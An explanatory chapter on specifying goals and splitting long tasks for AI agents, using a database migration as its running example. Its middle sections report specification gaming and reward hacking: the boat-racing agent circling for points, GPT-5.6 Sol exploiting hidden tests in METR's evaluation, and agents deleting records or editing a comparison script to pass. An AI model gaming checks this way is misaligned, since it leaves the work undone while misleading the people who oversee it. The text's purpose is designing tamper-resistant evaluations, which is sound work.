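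A reward lets the agent trade speed against risk, as a utility-based agent does, but the highest score may not come from the intended result. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race. A company that gave its migration agent one point per row on the new server would make the same mistake, because the botched second copy, which left 320,000 rows, would score higher than the correct result of 200,000.

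An agent can run tests as it works and get a quick answer that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. But tests cover only what someone thought to check. Comparing record counts, for example, would miss the garbled accents.

For most long tasks, I would describe the end state first and derive the tests from that description line by line, since the other forms of a goal are attempts to bring about the end state or measure it. I would specify a procedure only where the order matters, such as testing the backup before retiring the server.

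### When to keep, revise or drop a goal

An agent on a long task also has to decide whether to carry on when things go wrong. Researchers working on *belief-desire-intention* agents took up this question in the late 1980s. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true, desires are the situations it would like to bring about, and intentions are the ones it has committed to.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque introduced the problem in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) with a household robot called Willie. Its owner asks for a beer, and Willie agrees but later decides to do something else. The manufacturer makes Willie more committed, and it then brings the beer even after its owner has said "never mind". After another repair, Willie fetches the last bottle in the house, smashes it on the way and leaves. Its rules allow it to drop a goal that has become impossible, and smashing the last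 bottle makes this goal impossible.

Cohen and Levesque say an agent has a *persistent goal* to bring about $p$ when it believes that $p$ is false now, wants $p$ to be true later, and won't give up this aim until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ can never be true. They also define a version tied to a reason $q$, in which the agent may also drop the goal when it stops believing $q$. For Willie, $q$ is that the owner wants a beer. For the migration, it might be that the company still plans to leave the old server.

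Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) distinguished three degrees of commitment. A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention once it believes success is no longer possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps an intention only as long as the intention is still one of its goals. If the disk were full and the agent couldn't enlarge it, a blindly committed agent would keep trying to copy, while a single-minded one would give up.

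None of these quite fits an agent that works for somebody else. If a copy attempt fails, the agent should keep the goal and change its plan. If it thinks the goal is impossible, it should stop and say why, because it may be wrong and the owner may know another way. Only the owner should revise the goal, for example by allowing orders to stop for two hours. If the company cancels the move, the agent should drop the goal at once but leave the servers usable. The agent also must not get out of a task by making it impossible, as in the case of the smashed bottle.

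All these definitions also depend on what the agent believes, so an agent that wrongly believes it has moved every record can stop. A test run and judged by something other than the agent can keep it working. This matters more as developers make agents more persistent. Claude Code and Codex now have a /goal command. Jacobs reports in *Meet "loop engineering"* that it keeps an agent working through a task instead of stopping after each reply.

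### Plan files and lists of failing features

Companies that sell coding agents now recommend writing the goal into files. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* provides a template for Codex's plans, and OpenAI credits a very similar file with letting Codex work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The plan must contain everything an agent or a human novice would need with no memory of earlier work. It must also describe acceptance as behaviour that a person can verify, such as "opening this address returns OK" rather than "added a HealthCheck struct", because a program can contain the struct and still do nothing useful. Steps should be safe to repeat, and a migration or destructive operation needs a backup or another way to recover. The agent also logs its decisions and the reasons for them.

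I would change two instructions in OpenAI's template before using it on a customer database. The first is to resolve ambiguities without help and not ask for next steps. That saves time on code that someone can revise later, but it's dangerous when the next step is retiring a server. The second is to keep revising the plan. Since the plan contains the acceptance conditions, the agent could weaken them as it works.

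OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a setup that partly avoids this. One file holds the target, with goals, non-goals, hard constraints, deliverables and a "done when" list, and another holds the plan. The developer wanted to freeze the target so that Codex wouldn't build something impressive but wrong. Codex then worked for about 25 hours and wrote some 30,000 lines of code for a design tool, which the developer called real and testable but not ready for production. Since Codex had full access, it could presumably have edited the target too. This was one run with no comparison, so it can't show how much the files contributed.

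Anthropic's November 2025 post *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes what happened when agents received only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai", the company's chat website. They tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done.

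Anthropic's engineers therefore had the first session expand the request into a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. One feature is that the "New Chat" button creates a fresh conversation, and its entry includes five steps for checking this, from opening the main page to finding the conversation in the sidebar. An agent that checks the project halfway through then finds a long list of unfinished work. But an agent wrote the list, so someone has to check it for missing features, which would never show as failing.

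The engineers stored the list as JSON, a structured data format. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, their models overwrote JSON less often than lightly formatted text, though JSON doesn't prevent destructive edits.

In the later system, the building agent and a separate evaluating agent agreed on what "done" meant before each stretch of coding. They set 27 criteria for one stretch, which included a game's level editor. When a stronger model came out, the engineer stopped dividing the work into stretches but kept the planning agent. Anthropic reports that without a written specification, the building agent started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. These are one engineer's observations, not a controlled experiment, but they suggest that better models still need a written goal.

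Some goals can't be tested at all. The same engineer replaced the question "is this design beautiful?" with four criteria: overall coherence, originality, craft and ease of use. The designs improved, but a phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" had the side effect of pushing them towards a similar look.

### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent whose goal is to pass a test may pass it without doing the work. In the migration, it could make the record counts match by deleting 50 records from the old server, or edit the comparison script so that it always prints "match".

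METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, in human working time, for OpenAI's model. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

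The estimate depends almost entirely on how one counts those runs.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three out of six) if the evaluator leaves out the four tasks it cheated on, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Those rates put tasks of that length beyond the model's horizon, exactly at it or well within it, respectively. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, so a few runs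 can change the estimate a lot.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. Other benchmark results and the general trend led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

A company that wants its database moved should count cheating as failure, because a run that passes by cheating leaves the work undone. But 11.3 hours may then be too low as a measure of ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. METR also thinks that prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so clear rules may help.

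### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also be wrong in the other direction. SWE-bench Verified, once a standard benchmark for coding agents, consists of 500 problems from open-source projects. The model receives the program's code and a description of a fault, and its repair has to pass tests it can't see.

OpenAI helped to build this set and later audited 138 of its problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests, the description or both. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, the tests for one problem required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct repair that used a different name failed.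 In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for, as in one problem where the tests covered three faults and the description covered only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI selected. It comes to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so there was little improvement left to measure.

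Some models also passed flawed tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a setting that was required by the tests but missing from the description, and the software version that had introduced it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found similar faults in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The faults included overly strict tests, vague or misleading descriptions, and tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers considered the last of these the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's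 *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least a tenth of all tasks are broken ones that a model still passed. So the flaws don't simply make models look worse than they are, and adding the broken share back to a score doesn't correct it.

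### Making the tests harder to fool

The agent shouldn't be able to edit the tests, the expected results or the program that runs them. In the migration, the company can keep all three under an account the agent can't write to, and have the harness run the comparison. The expected results should come from a copy of the old database that the agent can't change. Otherwise the agent can still make the counts match by deleting records from the old database. If customers keep placing orders during the migration, the company also needs a protected log of those changes to compare with.

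Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to tailor its work to them, but the SWE-bench audits show that a hidden test may enforce a requirement nobody told the agent about. The company should state every requirement and hide only the specific test cases. For example, it can tell the agent that customers must be able to search by name, without revealing that the test will search for Zoë.

The goal also has to define what counts as a match. When replacing old software, OpenAI recommends a file that lists the key scenarios, gives the old and new systems the same inputs and defines what "matching outputs" means. If the new server stores dates in a different format, comparing the raw data would reject it even if all the information were correct.

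The company can find many of these faults by testing the tests. An administrator migrates a small sample by hand and checks that it passes. Then she makes damaged versions of it, each with a single fault: a missing record, a duplicate record, a garbled accent, or a billing program still connected to the old server. Each of these should fail. A test is too weak if a damaged version passes and too strict if the correct one fails.

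Some tests will still have faults, so an agent that thinks a test is wrong should be allowed to stop, show its evidence and ask for a decision. If only a pass counts as success, an agent given an impossible test has to fail or cheat.

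## Splitting a goal into sub-tasks

An agent with 10 possible actions at each step of a 20-step task faces $10^{20}$ possible sequences. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years. If the agent knows four conditions it has to reach, five steps apart, the last of which is the goal itself, it can search each five-step stretch separately. That leaves $4 \times 10^5$ sequences, which the same computer could test in less than a thousandth of a second. In general, with $b$ actions per step and $d$ steps, $k$ evenly spaced sub-goals reduce the number of sequences from $b^d$ to $k \cdot b^{d/k}$.

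This works only if the sub-goals are right and nearly independent. A sub-goal is right if it lies on some path to the goal. Two sub-goals are independent if how the agent reaches the first doesn't affect whether it can reach the second. Suppose they aren't independent, so that ten different situations satisfy each sub-goal and the planner can find out which of them can lead to the goal only by searching on from each. In the worst case it searches $1 + 10 + 100 + 1{,}000$ stretches, or about 111 million sequences. That still takes only a tenth of a second, so a moderate amount of interference is tolerable. A wrong sub-goal is worse, because no amount of searching beyond a dead end will produce a plan.

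### Sub-goals that undo each other

Gerald Sussman found the classic example of interference in his doctoral research at MIT in the early 1970s. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the agent can move only one block at a time. It seems natural to split the goal into two sub-goals, "A is on B" and "B is on C", and to finish one before starting the other.

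| What the planner does | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gets A onto B first | C to the table, A onto B; then A to the table, B onto C; then A onto B again | 5 |
| Gets B onto C first | B onto C; then B to the table, C to the table, A onto B; then A to the table, B onto C, A onto B again | 7 |
| Mixes the two | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

In the first row, the planner has to lift A off B before it can move B, which undoes the sub-goal it just reached. In the second row, B and C are sitting on top of A, so the planner has to take the new stack apart. A planner that never undoes a finished sub-goal finds no plan. In the three-move plan, the first and third moves serve "A is on B" and the second serves "B is on C", so a planner that works on one sub-goal at a time can't produce it.

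Later planners dealt with this by leaving the order of actions open until something forces a particular order. Such a planner detects that putting A on B would block moving B, so it puts B on C first. Another solution is to choose better sub-goals. Achieving "C is on the table", "B is on C" and "A is on B", in that order, gives the shortest plan, and no step undoes an earlier sub-goal. The original split left out "C is on the table", which is easy to miss because it doesn't seem like part of the tower.

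The migration has the same problem. Two of the company's conditions are that the new server holds every record and that the shop takes orders. If the agent finishes copying the records and then turns to the shop, the next order goes to the old server and the copy is out of date again. A working plan mixes the two tasks. The agent pauses orders briefly while it copies the latest changes and switches the application to the new server.

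### Working back from a difference

STRIPS uses means-ends analysis, a method from the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote in 1957. The method is to pick a difference between the current state and the goal, then look for an action that reduces that kind of difference. If the action can't run yet, its missing precondition becomes the next sub-goal.

Newell and Simon give the example of a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference between the current situation and the goal is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent has to tell the shop that they need one, so they phone. The parent works out that the phone call is needed without being told.

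The method can find sub-goals for a task that no expert has seen, but it works on one difference at a time, and that approach fails on Sussman's blocks problem.

### Recipes from experts

An administrator who has moved ten databases knows how to split the job into sub-tasks, and *hierarchical task networks* let her write that knowledge down. They contain *primitive* tasks, which the agent can carry out directly, and *compound* tasks, which it has to split. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines a *method* for splitting a task as a triple of a compound task, a precondition and a task network. The network is a set of tasks $T$ with an ordering $\prec$, which may leave some pairs unordered.

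One method for the migration might look like this.

| Part of the method | Content |
|---|---|
| Compound task | Move the live database |
| Precondition | The new tables exist and are empty; the old database logs every change |
| Tasks | $t_1$ copy all records; $t_2$ pause orders; $t_3$ copy the logged changes; $t_4$ count the records on the old server; $t_5$ count them on the new one; $t_6$ switch the application over; $t_7$ resume orders |
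| Order | $t_1 \prec t_2 \prec t_3$, then $t_4$ and $t_5$ in either order, then $t_6 \prec t_7$ |

A second method for the same compound task could pause orders and then copy everything at once, with the precondition that a full copy takes less than 30 minutes. The planner picks a method whose precondition holds, replaces the compound task with the tasks in that method's network, and keeps splitting until only primitive tasks remain. For instance, it might split "Copy all records" into batches. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes robot missions in the same terms, and describes these networks as well suited to them because they show the decision points and dependencies.

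Unlike a STRIPS planner, a hierarchical planner considers only sequences that some method allows. It won't delete the backup to free disk space unless an expert wrote a method that does so, but it also won't enlarge a full disk without a method for that, even if the command is available. Writing the methods takes a lot of time, as *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes, and researchers have built programs that learn them from data. Planning with a hierarchy can still be hard. Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved in 1994 that if methods may call themselves without restriction, no program can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

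### Options

An agent that learns by trial and error can also work in units larger than a single action. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined these units in 1999 and called them *options*. An option has a start condition (the set of states where the agent may begin it), a policy that picks the actions while it runs, and a stopping condition $\beta(s)$ (the probability that it ends when it reaches state $s$). In the migration, "copy in batches" could be an option. It may start when the tables exist and the connection is open, its policy is to send the next batch, and it stops when all the records are copied, the disk is full or three tries have failed.

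The agent then learns the value of whole options. If option $o$ runs for $k$ steps from state $s$, earns $r$ along the way (with later points discounted) and ends in $s'$, training moves the estimate $Q(s,o)$ towards

$$r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s', o').$$

This is the rule from the Atari program, with one jump of $k$ steps in place of $k$ small ones. In a 20-step task built from five-step options, a reward at the end passes back through four decisions instead of 20. Options also improve exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that chose at random between "climb down the ladder" and "jump over the skull" would reach the key far sooner than one that pressed random buttons.

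But someone has to supply the options, or the agent has to discover them, and a bad option keeps the agent going past the point where it should have stopped. An agent restricted to its options may miss the best plan. If it can also choose single actions, the best plan stays available, but the search is larger. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, traces today's split between planner and executor to another early design, *feudal* reinforcement learning, in which a manager sets sub-goals and workers learn to reach them.

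### Language models that split their own tasks

A language model can propose sub-tasks in plain words without hand-written methods. In *least-to-most prompting*, which Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google introduced in 2022, the model breaks a question into a list of easier ones, then answers them in order, with each prompt including the earlier questions and answers. On SCAN, a test that turns commands such as "walk left twice and jump" into sequences of moves, an OpenAI model of that period scored at least 99% this way, compared with 16% using ordinary step-by-step reasoning. SCAN suits the method unusually well because its commands can be split at words like "and" and "twice".

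The wording of most tasks doesn't show how to split them into sub-tasks. *TaReD* (2026) argues that splitting by meaning alone ignores which operations the environment can execute. For example, a robot might get the sub-task "vacuum up the spill" in a kitchen without a vacuum cleaner.

Google's SayCan, also from 2022, tackled this by scoring every skill on a robot's fixed list. The language model estimates how useful each skill would be as the next step in following the instruction, a second network estimates the chance that the skill would work now, and the system multiplies the two. For example, if someone has spilled a drink, "Wipe the table" might get 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.05 for feasibility, because the robot isn't holding a sponge, for a score of 0.03. "Find a sponge" might get 0.3 for usefulness and 0.9 for feasibility, for a score of 0.27, so the system chooses it (these numbers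 are invented). It then adds the chosen step to the text and scores all the skills again. On 101 kitchen instructions, SayCan chose a correct sequence 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. The feasibility estimate covers only the next step, so SayCan could pick a step that works now but ruins a later one, as a naive planner does with Sussman's blocks.

*ADaPT* (2023) has the agent try the whole task first and splits it only if the agent fails. A planner then breaks the task into a few parts, the agent tries each one, and the planner splits any part that fails. Stronger agents therefore work in larger pieces, without anyone setting the size beforehand. With the models of 2023, this beat earlier methods by up to 28 percentage points on a household text game, 27 on an online shopping test and 33 on a crafting game. The method assumes that the agent detects its failures and that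 they do no harm, so it shouldn't be used for tasks like retiring an old server, where a failed attempt could do damage.

In newer systems, a language model called an *orchestrator* often splits the goal, hands each sub-task to a *sub-agent* (another run of a model with its own context window), and combines the results. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) explains that this is attractive because models reason worse over long inputs, so the longest context any one of them handles matters more than the total. Three sub-agents that read 40,000 tokens each may do better than one agent that reads 120,000. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a harness for everyday office requests, works through an ordered list of sub-tasks, passing later ones the accumulated results of earlier ones but not their full logs.

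A model that can split up a task won't necessarily do it well. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), which had models divide long documents among sub-agents, argues that neither ordinary training nor training on agent tasks teaches a model how to divide work. Reinforcement learning at a modest budget didn't fix this because the models rarely tried a good split, so the researchers trained them on examples of good splits. The weak sub-goal scores in Li and colleagues' household tests are consistent with the paper's argument.

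### How large a piece should be

Errors are harder to locate in large sub-tasks. If a sub-task takes 40 tool calls and ends with a wrong record count, any of the calls may be at fault, and the agent may have to repeat them all. But smaller sub-tasks require more handovers, and each handover can lose information. For example, if the agent that created the tables doesn't note which text encoding it chose, the agent that copies the records may garble every accented character.

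Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turned this trade-off into a formula. They measure losses as $-\ln(\text{probability of success})$, so that the losses of successive steps add up. Each step puts $k$ more tokens into the agent's context, each token in the context raises the loss on a step by $\lambda$, and each handover costs a fixed loss $h$. With pieces of $m$ steps, the part of the loss per step that depends on $m$ is, for a long task, about

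$$\frac{\lambda k m}{2} + \frac{h}{m}.$$

The first term grows because the agent carries more text, and the second shrinks because each handover covers more steps. The sum is lowest at $m = \sqrt{2h/(\lambda k)}$, which is a square root similar to the one for how often to replan.

Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They chose plausible values, $\lambda k = 0.002$ and $h = 0.02$, so a handover ruins the task about 2% of the time. The best size comes out at 4.5 steps. For a ledger of 100 transactions, their full formula gives these chances of finishing without a single error:

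| Steps per piece | Handovers | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 5% |
| 5 | 19 | 16% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% |
| 100 (one agent) | 0 | 0.002% |

Even the best size fails five times in six, since nobody checks or repairs anything in this calculation.

Anchan and Sen also tested the model on real runs with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model from OpenAI. They measured the effects of long contexts and handovers separately, and predicted that splitting a task into five-step pieces would start to work better than leaving it whole at about 10 steps. The split system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They ran no tasks shorter than 20 steps, so the predicted crossover at about 10 is untested, and the results cover only one language model and one kind of task.

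The formula also implies that one agent should do everything if the model were as accurate with a full context as with an empty one, because $\lambda$ would then be zero and handovers would only do harm. As models get better with long contexts, the best size for each piece increases. That may be why Anthropic's engineer could stop dividing the coding work into stretches when a stronger model came out.

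Robots show a similar pattern. In *StructRL* (2026), as a language model split robot tasks more finely, success rose and then fell, and the fall was proportionally larger on longer tasks. The million-move Hanoi system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the finest possible split, one move per sub-task, because the computation its voting needs grows exponentially with the number of moves in a sub-task.

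### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far of one agent against several. It covers six benchmarks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five ways of organising the work, for 260 configurations in all (one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks). The five were a single agent, *independent* agents whose answers the system joined together, *centralised* teams under an orchestrator, *decentralised* teams whose members debated with each other, and *hybrid* teams with an orchestrator and some direct messages between members. Every configuration had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so each member of a team had less computing to use than the single agent.

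| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analyst's questions) | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
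| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

Compared with a single agent, teams ranged from 81% better to 70% worse, with an average difference close to zero. The records of individual runs show why. For a finance question, one agent in a team read regulatory news, another searched company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent had to do all this in turn and didn't get far into any of it. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite to the grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

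Kim and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. They call it their most robust finding, but the evidence is weaker than that. The threshold is a ratio of two regression coefficients, and the margin of error of one of them runs from −0.07 to 0.16, so it could be zero. The coefficient that clearly survives their strictest statistical test is the one for the single agent's score alone. It shows that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams, but not whether a team adds anything. On Workbench, a decentralised team beat a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time, which contradicts the rule. The rule did predict the results on the two coding benchmarks well, though with only 20 tasks per configuration. It is a reason to try a single agent first, but the 45% threshold is too uncertain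 to plan around.

There is also a theoretical case for one agent. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team writes from $C$. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a standard theorem of information theory,

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't tell its reader more about the answer than the text it summarises. Tran and Kiela then gave one agent and several kinds of team equal numbers of thinking tokens, on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent came out best or statistically level at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for any real reasoning. Their explanation for many reported successes of teams is that the teams simply spent more.

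The theorem assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that teams can catch up when it doesn't, and Anchan and Sen measured this effect. The theorem also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside $C$. The finance agents fetched documents, so their messages could add information that no single context had held before.

A newer comparison uses models from this summer. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a single agent, three existing team designs and a new one of their own called SAIGE. These are the scores for GPT-5.6 Luna:

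| Benchmark | One agent | Three existing team designs | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command line) | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole program) | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday requests) | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

DeepSeek's results follow the same pattern, so the difference Kim and colleagues found between kinds of work persists in better models.

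Yuan and colleagues explain it with a graph of dependencies. They draw an arrow from one step to a later one if not knowing about the earlier step would make the later decision noticeably worse. An arrow is a *bridge* if removing it splits the graph into two separate parts. A handover at a bridge loses little because only that arrow connects the two parts. SAIGE starts a sub-agent only where it predicts a bridge. The everyday requests had 2.8 bridges on average, and the coding tasks had fewer. Splitting a task in the wrong place seemed to do more harm than missing a good place to split it, as a sub-agent could end up waiting for information that never arrived. Allowing more agents also lowered DeepSeek's score with SAIGE on the everyday requests, from 71.8 with at most four agents to 64.0 with at most six. The score was 66.4 when sub-agents could start their own sub-agents. The explanation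 is plausible but not established, because the researchers identified the bridges afterwards and were testing their own design.

Kim and colleagues found that splitting badly hurts performance on sequential work, yet it worked for Hanoi, which is entirely sequential. Anchan and Sen's ledger is sequential too. In Hanoi, however, the next agent needs only the positions of the disks and the rule for the next move, which fit in a few lines. The runs are also so long that a single agent would struggle to keep track of its own transcript. A PlanCraft task takes only a handful of steps, so the transcript stays short and handovers add work without any benefit. Whether splitting helps depends on how much the later steps need to know about the earlier ones and how long the task is, and knowing that a task is sequential is a poor guide to either.

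### Where to cut

Someone splitting a long task can start by listing what each step needs from the earlier ones. In the migration, copying needs the table layout and the text encoding. The switch-over needs the counts to match while orders are paused. Retiring the old server needs a tested backup, a clean error log, a person's approval and a list of every program that ever used the old database.

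It makes sense to split a task where the next agent needs to know little and something can test what it is given. After the backup, the next agent needs only the file's location and evidence that it restores. Creating the tables and filling them belong with one agent, because there is more to pass on than it looks: choices about encoding, date formats and column lengths affect both steps. The steps from pausing orders to resuming them also belong with one agent, because they share a 30-minute limit and a handover would use some of it up. Where it isn't clear whether two decisions depend on each other, Yuan and colleagues' results support keeping them together.

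An irreversible action should be its own sub-task, and only that sub-task should include permission to perform it. Otherwise, an agent assigned to find disk space may also have permission to delete the old server.

| Sub-task | Steps in the original plan | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Make a backup | 1 and 2 | The location of a backup that restores |
| Fill the new tables | 3 and 4 | All records up to a stated time, and the encoding used |
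| Switch over | 5 and 6, plus pausing orders, copying the last changes and resuming | The application on the new server, and both counts |
| Watch | 7 | A week's errors |
| Retire the old server | 8 | The old server is off |

If one of these sub-tasks keeps failing in rehearsals on copies of the servers, the company can split it further and leave the others unchanged.

Finding the forgotten programs that use the old database is a good job for several agents at once, unlike any of the five sub-tasks. One sub-agent can search the company's code, another the scheduled jobs and a third the server's connection records. If they have read-only access, they can't interfere with each other. Each brings back facts that nobody had before, and the orchestrator needs only a list of names from them.

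## Checking each sub-task before the next begins

Splitting a task makes it possible to test each piece before the next one builds on it. An agent that gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99 finishes the whole task without an error 37% of the time. If the harness checks the work after every ten steps, the agent can redo any block of ten that fails, starting from the state before that block, until it passes. With a check that catches 95% of failed blocks and never rejects a good one, the agent's chance of success rises to about 95%, even though its accuracy at each step is the same.

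A block goes right with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$ and wrong with probability 0.096. The check lets 5% of the bad blocks through, or about 0.0048 of all attempts. The agent repeats the other bad attempts, so the attempt that finally passes is a good one with probability

$$\frac{0.904}{0.904 + 0.0048} \approx 0.9947,$$

and $0.9947^{10}$ is about 0.95. The repeats raise the average amount of work from 100 steps to 110.

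| Share of failed blocks caught | Chance that the whole task succeeds | Average steps, including repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 100 |
| 50% | 60% | 105 |
| 80% | 81% | 108 |
| 90% | 90% | 109 |
| 95% | 95% | 110 |
| 99% | 99% | 110 |

Checks also raise false alarms. If a block goes right with probability $b$, and the check rejects a bad block with probability $c$ and a good one with probability $a$, then a block that passes is good with probability

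$$\frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a) + (1-b)(1-c)}.$$

When $c$ is 95%, a false-alarm rate of 10% lowers the chance of success only from 95% to 94%, but raises the average work to 122 steps. Strictness doesn't help unless the check rejects bad blocks more often than good ones. A check that rejects 95% of all blocks, good and bad alike, leaves the chance of success at 37%, and the agent needs about 2,000 steps to finish.

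Checking also takes work. If each check takes as much work as two steps and there are no false alarms, the spacing between checks affects the total work more than the chance of success.

| The check runs after every | Chance of success | Average cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 95% | 303 |
| 10 steps | 95% | 132 |
| 100 steps | 92% | 256 |

A single check at the end works nearly as well as ten, but only if the agent can restart the whole task. In the database migration it can't, because the old server is gone by then.

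The calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, but real errors often repeat. An agent that has the wrong text encoding in its notes will garble the accents on every attempt, and a check that compares only record counts will miss the error every time. A catch rate of 95% can therefore mean that a check catches all the common faults but never catches a particular rare one. If failures were independent, the check would reject three attempts in a row at the same block in fewer than 1% of runs, so an agent that fails three times in a row should suspect a lasting cause and stop retrying.

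### Validating the plan

The most dependable checks are proofs about a plan. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe a program that validates plans written in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. They first built it for an international competition, where it checked several thousand plans. The program tests each action's preconditions in turn, then the goal, and suggests repairs if the plan is flawed.

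VAL also handles conditions that must hold throughout an action, such as a battery staying above a minimum charge. Checking only the start and end of the action can miss a violation in between. One condition in the paper is that $t^4 - 3t + 1$ stays above zero between $t = 0$ and $t = 3$. The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 at $t = 1$. To find such violations, a validator has to work out where the expression crosses zero. Checks between sub-tasks can likewise miss a two-hour stop in orders during the switch-over.

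A validator's result depends on the description it receives. VAL would accept a migration plan that tests the backup after retiring the old server, because the eight-step table allows that order. Some goals can't be expressed in a planning language, such as the political, ambiguous and secret ones that Howey and colleagues mention. VAL can still check whether a plan for such a goal would run. But it checks the plan before execution, so it can't detect a connection that breaks later.

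*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) put checkers of this kind into a loop with a language model. The model proposes a plan, and outside programs called *critics* each check one aspect of it. Any problem a critic finds goes back to the model, which proposes another plan. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied this loop to travel planning. It turned the traveller's constraints into critics and ran the loop until a plan passed all of them or the model had used ten rounds.

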